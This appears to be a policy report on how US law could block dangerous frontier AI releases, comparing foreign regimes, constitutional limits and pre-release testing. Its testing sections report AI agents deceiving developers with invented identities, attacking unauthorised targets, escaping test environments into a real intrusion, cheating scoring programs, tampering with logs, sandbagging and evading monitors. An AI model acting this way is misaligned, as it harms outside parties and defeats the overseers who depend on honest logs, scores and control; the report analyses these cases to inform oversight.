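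SB 53, which he signed a year later, has no such bar. A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model by the time it releases the model, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer could lawfully publish an alarming assessment and release the model the same day, unless the release broke the developer's own published safety framework, in which case the state could fine it. Developers write those frameworks themselves, so a company that promises little has little risk of being fined for breaking its framework.

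California's 2026 legislation on AI assessors and auditors covers the people who check developers' claims. Better auditors would make bad results harder to hide, but rules about auditors do not by themselves let anyone block a model. Illinois's SB 315 relies on developers disclosing their safety practices, so it also leaves the decision to release with the company. Congress may still override all of these laws.

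### The United Kingdom's testers

Britain's AI Security Institute, part of the government's science department, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. No act of Parliament gives it the right to see a model or delay a release. The Labour government came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the companies that build the most powerful models, but Parliament has not passed a frontier AI bill. The institute tested Fable 5 before its release but had no formal say when the US government forced the model offline.

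### What a US law could borrow

The table compares the four systems on the points that matter most for a binding review.

| | European Union | China | New York and California | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If officials do nothing | Release goes ahead | No public launch | Release goes ahead | Release goes ahead |
| Power to stop a model | Yes, through requests backed by fines, or urgent interim orders | Yes, before and after launch | None based on a model's danger | None |
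| Speed | No fixed wait; investigations take months | Often several months before launch | No wait for officials | Depends on the agreement |
| What the public sees | A list of covered models | A list of registered services | Developers' frameworks and reports | Whatever the institute chooses to publish and may share |
| Appeal | EU Court of Justice | No special route | State courts, against fines | Nothing to appeal |

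The FRONTIER Act guarantees officials no time to examine a model before release. The EU's early notice and right of access would fill that gap. If Congress added both, testers could start work while a model was still in training, and a short deadline before release would harm their tests less. Officials may move slowly when they begin by asking questions, as they did in Europe's first months. European officials were still asking in November about break-ins that had become public in July, whereas the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5 in about a day.

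China's practice of publishing numerical pass marks is worth copying. A numerical standard would have given Anthropic a target to meet in June. However, hacking ability is harder to score than a refusal, and published tests are easier to game. China's choice of risks also shows that a government that controls permission to launch can use it to police opinions, so an American law should name the dangers that justify a block and exclude lawful speech.

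New York's abandoned rule suggests that Congress could forbid releases that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and let the government ask a court to enforce the ban. The ban would not depend on a licence or an official order for each model, so a developer would have to weigh the risk before every launch, even if the agency was short of staff. However, a company and a court may read "unreasonable" differently, and a company acting in good faith might learn the court's reading only after its model was on sale.

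Britain's institute built up skilled staff and working relationships with developers without any power to compel them. With more money, the American centre could do the same while Congress debates stop orders. Developers may be less open with testers once a bad result can block a launch, so a law that adds a power to block should also add a legal right of access.

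## What legal powers does a block need, and what limits them?

To keep a dangerous model off the market, officials must learn of the danger, support their finding with evidence, and issue an order that the developer will obey and a court will uphold. No current federal law gives them the power to do all of this for AI models. Congress could pass such a law, but free-speech law would affect how the procedure must work, especially when a developer wants to publish a model's parameters.

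### The parts of a blocking power

Officials need access to the model and to the developer's own findings about it. If access depends on the developer's consent, they may have to rely on tips from outsiders, like the one from Amazon that led to the Fable 5 suspension. The FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would let the commerce secretary suspend a model, would solve part of this problem. It would require the largest developers to show a licensed private evaluator their unredacted records at any time, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, but it would not require them to admit government testers.

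A duty to disclose can also face a legal challenge, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes California as an early test case. xAI has sued the state over a law that requires developers to describe their training data. Confidential reports to an agency are probably easier to defend than forced publication, since the company does not have to address the public.

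The law also has to state what officials must find and how sure they must be. The two are easy to confuse when the finding is itself about a probability. Suppose tests suggest a 10% chance that a model will enable a cyberattack costing more than $1 billion. If officials had to show that an attack was likely, they could not stop the model. The FRONTIER Act requires only a "foreseeable and material risk" of such an attack, and a 10% chance could well be material. Officials and the developer would then argue about whether the tests support the 10% figure. If the developer contests a provisional order at a hearing, the secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order, but the bill does not define that phrase.

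Officials also need a baseline for judging how much risk a model adds, and the bill is unclear about whether that baseline includes other AI models. Help with a weapon counts as a catastrophic risk only if it "is not publicly available". But a separate exclusion for public information covers only information that people can find outside foundation models, the bill's term for general-purpose AI models. In June, Anthropic's best argument was that weaker public models could find the same software flaws as Fable 5. Under the bill, Anthropic could cite the first clause to support that argument, and Commerce could cite the second to reject it.

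If the law doesn't name a decision-maker, several agencies can act and none has to answer for the result. In July the head of the export-control bureau told Congress that analysing Fable 5's risks was another office's job. Under the FRONTIER Act, only the commerce secretary can order a halt because of an imminent catastrophe. That makes responsibility clear, but nobody else can order one if the secretary is slow or too friendly with the developer.

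Officials also need a way to hold a model back while they check the facts. Otherwise they must either let the release go ahead or ban it indefinitely on little evidence. The FRONTIER Act's 45-day provisional order serves this purpose. A developer that asks for a hearing at once can cut it to 37 days, because the order lapses a week after the secretary rules unless a final order replaces it. The secretary could not issue a second provisional order on the same facts.

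Officials need remedies short of a ban for dangers that are moderate or fixable. The FRONTIER Act allows partial restrictions and requires every order to describe any fix that would remove the danger.

Because a rich company might pay a fine rather than comply, the bill also lets the attorney general ask a court to enforce an order. The court must do so if the company has violated the order or is about to. The company could not use that case to argue that a final order was invalid, so it could not ignore the order first and challenge it later. The order would also bind anyone who knows about it and helps the company break it, which could include a cloud provider.

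Without court review, a company has no remedy against a mistaken or vindictive order. Under the FRONTIER Act, a final order can be challenged in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a schedule for the case within 10 days. The order stays in force unless the court decides otherwise. The judge can overturn it if it is arbitrary or unlawful, but not merely because another decision would have been better. The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to be able to override restrictions. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress cannot cancel an executive decision by its own vote, so it would have to pass a law, which the president could veto.

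### How far existing powers reach

Export-control law is the fastest of the existing powers and one of the hardest to challenge. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts decisions made under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which normally requires agencies to invite comment on new rules and lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution or exceeded the statute, but it is much less likely to win by arguing that they misjudged the evidence.

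The June order against Anthropic may have gone beyond the statute. According to the Harvard Law Review, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the order applied to every foreign national. The letter also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology. Neither provision establishes that using a model is an export. The Commerce Department's rules cover the "release" of technology or source code to a foreigner, and a Fable user sees only the model's answers. In 2016 the department said that potential access to technology was not a release.

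Commerce could reply that the answers give away the technology, because a rival can train its own model on a huge number of them, a technique known as distillation. But an expert can sometimes do something similar with ordinary software, by reconstructing the source code from the object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. The export rules still do not treat sharing object code with a foreigner inside the United States as an export.

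Rozenshtein suggests a narrower theory, in which individual answers count as technology if they contain what someone needs to build a controlled item, such as a hacking tool. This fits the danger better, but the letter restricted the models themselves and identified no such answers. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted whether existing law covered it.

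Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* argues in the government's favor that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that if a bypass could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, it is cautious to suspend access before debating the technical merits. That is a good reason for the government to be able to act quickly, but it does not settle whether Congress gave the Commerce Department this power. Even if courts accepted the department's theory, export law would not stop Americans from using a model, and it generally exempts software the developer has already published.

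The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president regulate or block transactions that involve foreign interests. Officials have used it to stop companies from providing certain cloud services to Russia, so it may cover remote access more clearly than export law does. Under *50 U.S.C. § 1621*, the president must first declare a national emergency, notify Congress and publish the declaration.

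However, the act does not let the president restrict "informational materials", a category that includes books, films and news. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on this exception when they blocked President Trump's restrictions on TikTok. Legion LegalTech, the Anthropic customer that sued in June, argued that Fable and its answers are informational materials too. If a court agreed, the government could not use this act to cut foreigners off from a model.

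The Defense Production Act is better suited to collecting information than to blocking a release. It lets the president put defence orders ahead of private contracts and require companies to answer questions about industrial capacity. President Biden used it in a 2023 executive order to make developers report safety tests, and nobody challenged that requirement in court before President Trump revoked the order. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that the act is meant to secure supplies for national defence, not to keep products off the market. Mark and Scher think officials could at most use it to steer cloud computing towards vetted customers. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to be able to halt dangerous AI development, so he had no obvious motive to understate the government's powers.

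None of these laws clearly lets officials order an American company to stop serving American customers, and an executive order cannot fill that gap.

### Clear permission from Congress

In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a question of great economic and political importance. The Environmental Protection Agency had used a clean-air law, which required it to find the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants, to push the country from coal towards gas, wind and solar power. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court held that judges should interpret statutes themselves rather than defer to an agency's reading.

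Mark and Scher are certain the 2022 ruling would apply to a licensing system for AI. A developer could argue that Congress passed export laws to keep technology from foreign adversaries, and that Commerce cannot use them to license an American industry. The government could respond that Congress deliberately chose broad language, and that judges have traditionally deferred more to presidents on national security. The developer seems to have the better argument against a broad licensing system, but the government has a better chance of defending a single emergency order.

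A new statute could resolve this by stating that officials may suspend a model's release. Congress would also have to provide an "intelligible principle", a standard to guide officials in using the power. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe provides one. The phrase "unacceptable risk to society", from Amodei's November principles, might also be enough, since courts rarely strike down a law for giving officials too little guidance. But that phrase would make it easier for each developer to argue that Congress never meant to cover its model.

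Even an agency with clear authority can take months to write rules. For a major rule, Mark and Scher count up to 90 days of White House review, 30 to 60 days of public comment, and up to 90 more days of review, for a total of up to 240 days after the rule is drafted. The FRONTIER Act sets a 180-day deadline for its main rules. Congress can exempt rules from White House review, and Mark and Scher think a short deadline can have the same effect. In the meantime, the secretary could issue emergency orders, which don't depend on the rules.

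### Are software and model weights speech?

In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Federal export rules required a licence before he could publish it. A district court accepted that source code is speech, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled in his favour. The panel did not extend protection as speech to object code, because people do not use it to exchange ideas. The case ended before the Supreme Court could consider it, and Mark and Scher stress that it is not binding precedent.

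A year later, in *Junger v. Daley*, the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said courts should consider what a program can do when weighing the government's reasons for restricting it. Other courts have taken a similar approach and upheld limits on software for breaking copy protection and files for making guns.

A model's trained parameters, or weights, seem closer to object code. They are billions or trillions of numbers that a computer uses to produce answers, and engineers do not communicate with each other through them. Mark and Scher therefore expect courts to protect the algorithms people write to train models, but probably not the weights. They also expect courts to protect much of the text people produce with a model, because users have a right to speak and readers have a right to receive that speech.

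Others want broader free-speech protection for AI. Dean Ball, quoted in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, wants lawsuits to establish that creating, distributing and using frontier AI are all protected expression, and argues that it should matter that the technology is a large *language* model. TechFreedom's *AI Outputs Are Protected by the First Amendment* warns against letting a government decide what AI can say, and argues that most proposed limits on outputs, such as bans on AI companions for minors and on expert advice from AI, would fail in court. That argument applies less directly to suspending a model because it can hack into power stations, since the purpose is to prevent attacks rather than to control what AI says.

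The Supreme Court has not ruled on whether a model's weights or answers are speech. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume that they are and to design the procedure accordingly. The institute's project page, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), describes the analysis as a starting point.

### The rule against prior restraint

American courts are especially suspicious of orders that stop speech before it happens. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused the government's request to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher read that case as allowing such an order only if publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". In 1979 a district judge did stop a magazine from printing what it called the secret of the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar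 information.

A forecast that a model might help someone attack a power grid would probably not meet the Pentagon Papers standard. Courts are more likely to accept a licensing system if its procedure protects the applicant. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) concerned a state board that had to approve films before cinemas could show them. Mark and Scher derive four safeguards from this and later cases: clear standards, a prompt decision, access to a court, and a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

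If courts treated models as speech, some proposals would do better on this test than others. Anthropic's October draft would do best, because Commerce would have to convince a judge before it could block a model. The FRONTIER Act sets standards and deadlines and places the burden on the secretary, but a developer under a provisional order could wait more than a month to reach a judge. The developer could go to court sooner to argue that the act was unconstitutional, but perhaps not to argue that the order violated its right to speak. Congress could fix this by allowing immediate court review of provisional orders. An approval regime with no deadline would do worst, because officials could prevent publication by not answering.

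Officials may not need these safeguards if a rule does not regulate content. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Supreme Court decided that a city could require permits for large events in its parks without providing them. Requiring a test of whether a model can break into a computer looks like regulating conduct, but a test of whether it will explain how to make a virus depends on what the model writes. A court might therefore apply strict scrutiny to the second requirement, which means the rule must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest.

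Courts can uphold even a content-based rule. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government ban people from teaching peaceful dispute resolution to designated terrorist groups, without proof that the groups were planning an attack. Mark and Scher think help with biological weapons is a comparable danger, but they also think some judges may find loss of control over AI too abstract. Officials would therefore do better in court with repeated test results than with a general theory of how AI might become dangerous.

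### Due process

The Fifth Amendment bars the federal government from taking property without due process of law, which normally means notice and a fair hearing. Mark and Scher think this requirement poses little danger to an approval regime, as long as the law specifies what a developer is entitled to and when. An order against a model already on sale is harder to defend, because the company has customers and revenue to lose. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh that loss, the chance of a mistake and the government's reasons for acting. In an emergency, they often let officials act first and hold the hearing afterwards.

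The FRONTIER Act follows this pattern, since the secretary can skip the usual warning in an emergency. At the hearing, the developer can see all the information the secretary relied on. This rule has no exception for classified evidence, so officials might have to choose between sharing an intelligence report and leaving it out of their case. A developer's best objection would be that the secretary who issued the order also chooses who conducts the hearing.

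### One warning, four designs

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on 20 March. On 10 March an outside evaluator reports that testers who got past the safeguards used the model to shut down a replica of a power company's control system in six of ten attempts. The evaluator thinks a real attack could cost more than $1 billion. The developer disagrees and says its monitoring would catch an attacker in time.

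| Design | Who must act to prevent the launch | On what proof | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary framework | The developer | None set by law | Launch on 20 March |
| Anthropic's October draft | Commerce, then a federal judge | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | Launch on 20 March |
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | A preliminary determination of a present or impending catastrophic risk | Launch on 20 March |
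| Approval regime | Nobody; officials must act to allow it | The developer must show that the model is safe enough | No launch |

Under the voluntary framework, no federal law requires the evaluator or the developer to pass the warning on to the government. If the developer does alert the government, officials have ten days to test the model, a third of the time the June executive order allows. They can then ask for a delay. If the developer refuses, the Commerce Department could try sending an export-control letter, which would take effect immediately. But a developer that can check its users' nationality could still release the model to Americans.

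Under Anthropic's draft, as Baker Botts describes it, the evaluator must tell Commerce by 13 March if it considers the risk imminent. Government lawyers would then have a week to build a court case from a technical report, and the developer would probably argue that nobody is preparing an attack. A judge who needed more time could keep the model off the market with a temporary restraining order. Under the ordinary federal rules, an order issued without hearing the developer normally lasts no more than 14 days, so one signed on 18 March would expire on 1 April unless the judge extended it.

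The FRONTIER Act also gives the evaluator 72 hours to report, so the secretary would know by 13 March. A week is enough time to warn the developer and ask for a fix. If the developer doesn't provide one, the secretary could issue an order on 18 March without going to court, and it would last until 2 May at the latest. The secretary could also allow the launch on condition that only verified security firms can use the model's hacking abilities. This design is the best suited to a late warning, but it works only if the secretary wants to act. Both bills require the 72-hour report only for an imminent risk, so an evaluator that calls the danger grave but distant might not have to tell Commerce straight away.

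Under an approval regime, the evaluator's report becomes part of the developer's application. Officials who need another month can take it without issuing an order, because the developer's planned launch date has no legal force. But if they approved the model before the evaluator finished, they would need a power to suspend the approval, along with a standard of proof and a hearing. A licensing law therefore also needs something like a stop order to deal with evidence that arrives after approval.

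### Published weights and foreign developers

A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch the model off. If the company publishes the weights, anyone can download and run the model, and an order can remove only the company's copy. Officials therefore have to act before an open-weight model is published.

A suspension order under the FRONTIER Act would cover modified versions of the model, including retrained or compressed copies. But it would bind only the developer, companies connected to the developer, and people who know of the order and work with them. Someone with no ties to the developer who had already downloaded the weights would be free to keep using them. The bill treats publishing the weights of an existing model as a major change that requires a new risk report, but the developer could publish the report and the weights on the same day.

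There is a good case for letting officials delay the publication of model weights on weaker evidence than they would need for other releases, because publication can't be reversed, while a mistaken delay sets the developer back only a few weeks. But a developer would also have its best free-speech argument here, because publishing weights is the kind of release most like Bernstein's publication of Snuffle. A short hold with immediate access to a judge would give officials time to finish their tests and would be easier to defend than a ban. The hold would have to come before any leak, because an order can quickly lose its purpose once someone else publishes, as the hydrogen-bomb case shows.

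Foreign developers can be harder to block. Congress can regulate a foreign company that sells access to its model in the United States, and a court can fine the company if it has American offices or assets. A company with neither could ignore a block. Officials could still put pressure on American businesses that work with it, such as a cloud provider that hosts its model under contract. It is less clear that they could stop a provider from hosting the model if it had downloaded the weights and had no dealings with the developer.

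Existing emergency powers may be more useful against foreign models than against American companies. A 2019 executive order lets the government restrict information technology from foreign adversaries, and the Harvard Law Review notes that it was designed for imports. The exception for informational materials could still limit its use. Any restriction would also apply only in the United States, so an attacker elsewhere could keep using the model against American targets.

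## Can tests before release catch the dangers in time?

A government order to block a model would have to rest on test results. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published some of the most detailed results of 2026, on how well models attack computer networks. These results are good evidence of what particular models can do under stated conditions. But most of the bills in Congress would require officials to judge how much damage a release would cause, and the results are weaker evidence of that.

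### What the British testers found

AISI uses two main kinds of hacking test. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model must exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve hidden data. In a cyber range, it must complete many such steps in sequence on a simulated network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports results from both kinds of test for the model, which Anthropic withheld from general release in April. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

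The main range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that AISI thinks would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. It failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment, but it got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial ones. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that about a month later, a newer version of the model finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. A certificate based on the April test would already have been out of date.

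AISI then built harder ranges. One of these, Zero Energy, imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive research. Its internal traffic is encrypted or signed, its machines have automated protection, and it has no planted attack route. The models started with access to the network but no login details, and had to take administrative control of the research computers.

A third test instead measured whether a model attacks unauthorised targets. The test involved supply-chain attacks, in which someone tampers with software that other people will install.

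| Test and date of publication | Result | Safeguards | What AISI simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, April | Mythos Preview finished 3 of 10 runs | Not stated | A weakly defended company network |
| Supply-chain test, September | GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, GPT-5.5 in none | Cyber classifiers off | Open-source projects, their developers and other internet targets |
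| Zero Energy, December | GPT-6.2 Astra finished 12 of 12 runs, GPT-6 Astra all 11 that ran to completion, GPT-5.6 Sol none | Off | A hardened company network without human defenders |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median Zero Energy run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). The French news agency AFP reported just over five hours, which may refer to the fastest run. The older GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The models also devised new techniques and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

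A setup error made Zero Energy easier than AISI intended, because the models could reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the network's edge. AISI described this as a position of "assumed compromise", as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The testers had also turned off a Windows security feature that did not work well in the simulation. Yet AISI called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test*. That is reasonable for the models' general hacking skill, since a bigger budget or a human helper could improve their results. It is too strong for their ability to break into a company from outside, because the setup error let them skip part of that problem.

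The supply-chain results are harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). It often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. After AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, the model still occasionally attacked simulated targets on the internet.

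OpenAI found the opposite in its own tests. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings can be right, because ordinary programming offers few occasions for an attack, whereas AISI drew on earlier incidents to look for a known kind of failure. But an official who read only one of the reports could have misjudged whether Astra was safer than its predecessor.

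### From ability to harm

Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to connect results like these to a foreseeable and material risk of catastrophe. Zero Energy supports the first part of that argument, that a model can take over a protected network without human help. A real attacker would also have to get past the model's safeguards and the target's security staff, and then do a great deal of damage. AISI's exercise ended when the model gained control, before any damage would have started.

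Peter Haigh, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote that the result does not prove AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Many real networks are less secure than the simulated one.

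Tests of a model with its safeguards off matter more if people can defeat those safeguards. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so officials can't assume that a model's safeguards will hold, but they also can't assume that every customer will break them. To justify blocking a release, they would need to test the model without safeguards and measure how much time and skill an attacker needs to get past them.

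Sceptics also point out, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, yet its launch brought no catastrophe. This is a reason not to block a model on a high score alone. But the abilities could still be dangerous, because the safeguards developers release with their models may have prevented harm, and a few months without a disaster reveal little about the risk of a rare one.

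The gap is wider for biological weapons. Testers can watch a model take over a simulated network, but they cannot let a volunteer finish making a dangerous virus to check the model's advice. They have to test separate steps and estimate how they would combine, so a court would have less direct evidence of the harm than it would for cyberattacks.

### How a test can mislead

Testers can underestimate a model by stopping too soon. They limit how many tokens (pieces of text usually shorter than a word) a model may use on each attempt. AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, and its results were still improving at the limit. In other work, the institute found that raising such limits changes both what a model appears able to do and how fast the field appears to be advancing. A tester with little time or money may therefore clear a model that could do much more for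 a patient attacker than it did in the tests.

A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging, so a low score alone is not enough for a regulator to rule out a danger. If a low score meant permission to launch, testers would need a way to tell whether the model lacked a dangerous ability or was hiding it. In December 2025 AISI used an "auditing game" to evaluate ten methods of detecting sandbagging.

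Models can also recognise a test. In April 2026 AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw into a sealed environment and tried to hide where it was running. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred the identity of one of its human operators, and worked out a timeline of some of the research there.

AISI said the main limitation of its supply-chain results was that models may recognise they are being tested. A model that suspects a test may behave better than it otherwise would, or it may attack more freely because it thinks no real people can get hurt. GPT-6 Astra's rate of 29.2% could therefore be higher or lower than its rate on the real internet.

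Making the test environment more realistic can be dangerous. According to AISI, some agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during an exercise that compared two ranges, using seven models over 122 runs. OpenAI reported that AISI had given the agents live internet access so they could work more like a human attacker. Of the 19 events AISI identified, two involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the others involved another developer's models. AISI ran Zero Energy with the internet off, which protected outsiders but made the test less realistic.

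Cheating also makes scores harder to interpret. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its hacking tests. A model that finds a shortcut to the hidden data may score well without the skill the test was meant to measure. In a different test, the same shortcut could be the most important finding, because it shows that the model ignores limits. Testers therefore have to read records of what the models did as well as count successes.

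Finally, a model can become too capable for a test to show how much it can do. In May 2026 AISI reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were succeeding nearly 100% of the time and beginning to exceed the limits of its method for tracking hacking ability, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Time-horizon tests by METR, the nonprofit evaluator, estimate the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR considers its estimates unreliable above 16 hours because it has too few tasks that long.

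New tests take time to build. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the Zero Energy test, and the models solved it the first time it was used. The results came out on 1 December, about three months after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. A law could require a developer to wait for testers, but it can't make the testers build a suitable test before they know what to look for.

### How many warnings would be false?

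Even an accurate test may produce mostly false alarms, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose developers submit 40 models, of which 2 are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of dangerous models but wrongly flags 10% of safe ones. On average, it flags 1.8 of the 2 dangerous models and 3.8 of the 38 safe ones. Only 32% of the 5.6 flagged models are dangerous.

Officials who blocked every flagged model would hold back about two safe models for each dangerous one. They would also miss, on average, two dangerous models in every ten batches of this size. The table compares three ways to change the rule. The higher threshold is assumed to catch 70% of dangerous models and wrongly flag 2% of safe ones.

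| Rule for blocking | Dangerous models blocked | Safe models blocked | Share of blocks that are correct | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test flags the model | 1.80 | 3.80 | 32% | 0.20 |
| Two tests both flag it | 1.62 | 0.38 | 81% | 0.38 |
| Either of two tests flags it | 1.98 | 7.22 | 22% | 0.02 |
| One test with a higher threshold | 1.40 | 0.76 | 65% | 0.60 |

Requiring two positive tests before blocking a model cuts false alarms by nine-tenths but almost doubles the number of dangerous models that get through. Blocking after either positive test lets fewer dangerous models through but raises more false alarms. A higher threshold also reduces false alarms, but it misses more dangerous models than any other rule here. The best choice depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to delay a harmless one.

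The figures for two tests assume that their errors are independent. If the same misleading feature causes errors in both tests, or the model recognises both as simulations, the second may add nothing, leaving the correct share at 32%. The second test should therefore use a different method and preferably a different team.

The share of warnings that are correct also depends on how common dangerous models are. If 10 of the 40 were dangerous, the original test would flag 9 of them and 3 safe models, so 75% of its warnings would be correct. Nobody knows the true proportion, and it may rise as models improve. A sensible rule would hold a model briefly for retesting after one positive test and require stronger evidence for a long block. The FRONTIER Act's provisional and final orders would allow this, although the secretary could issue a provisional order without any particular test result.

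### The danger before release

A check at release would not have stopped the break-in at Hugging Face, because the model chiefly responsible was one that OpenAI used only for its own research, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains. OpenAI was testing it and other models with reduced safeguards. The agents exchanged messages through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, reached the internet and entered other organisations' systems.

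OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, to investigate the agents' behaviour. The summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), reports that within four hours the agents had developed a cheat that worked across the whole hacking test. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept it, and tried to tamper with logs.

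CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier. OpenAI acknowledged that it had missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An outside evaluator with access to those records might have raised the alarm in June, but one who waited for a finished product would have seen nothing by then, and perhaps never would, because a company need not release a research model.

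The case for reviewing training and internal use is that companies may run their most capable models with the weakest protection at those stages. OpenAI states in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, customers' agents had protection that the company's own research agents lacked. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI now accepts that a model with such hacking ability needs safeguards during development as well as before deployment.

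There are good arguments against requiring a test before every internal use. Training produces many versions of a model, with no launch date at which officials could require a check. Safety researchers also need early access, so a waiting period could delay their work. Testing carries its own risk, because testers have to run the model. The July break-in happened during a test, and a rule requiring more tests of hacking ability would create more chances for accidents unless it also improved the conditions in which developers run them. Giving more people access to unfinished models would also give thieves more places to steal them from.

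These arguments are compatible with rules about how companies run their models in-house. A law could require companies to run models on an isolated network, monitor them continuously, and stop and report when an agent breaks out. Inspectors can check for these measures without predicting what a model will do. OpenAI's plan after the incident includes tighter network controls, automated security testing and software that monitors the reasoning a model writes down as it works.

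Monitoring also has limits. In its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when testers told them to try. The company has seen no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. This is somewhat reassuring, but a regulator would be unwise to rely on monitoring alone. The regulator would still need the power to halt a training run or an internal system after a serious warning.

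### Who should do the testing?

The proposals for binding review would rely on government testers, licensed private evaluators, or evaluators embedded in the companies.

| | Government testers | Licensed evaluators | Embedded evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The public | Usually the developer, unless the law creates a common fund | The government or a licensed organisation, depending on the design |
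| What they can see best | Dangers that require secret information to test | The model, safeguards and risk reports | Unfinished models and everyday decisions |
| Main risk | Political pressure and too few staff | Lenient reviews to win repeat business | Growing too close to the company |

Government testers can call on other agencies and private firms. AISI had the National Cyber Security Centre review Zero Energy's security design and built the range with SpecterOps, an American security company. But public testers can also have small budgets and face political pressure, as the American centre already does.

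Private evaluators bring more people and different methods to testing. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the company Irregular, describes tests against current commercial software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra improved substantially at three levels of difficulty but solved none of the challenges at the fourth, "Elite". Officials who saw only AISI's perfect scores could wrongly think that Astra had no remaining limits.

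Private testers often need the goodwill of the company whose model they test. Irregular, for example, thanked OpenAI for the depth of testing it allowed, though such thanks are also ordinary politeness. Anthropic suggested assigning evaluators at random, paying them from a common industry fund, and making them wait before they can take a job with a developer they reviewed.

The METR and Redwood investigation was a short public trial of embedded evaluation. Three investigators worked at OpenAI over six days, according to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a copy of METR's statement. METR wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. That is a good reason to trust METR's account of what the agents did.

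Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI still chose the period to investigate, asking for an analysis of 7 to 13 July only. The investigators could therefore explain the attack much better than they could explain why the company failed to prevent it in May and June. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, as posted on the forum LessWrong, asked for investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes.

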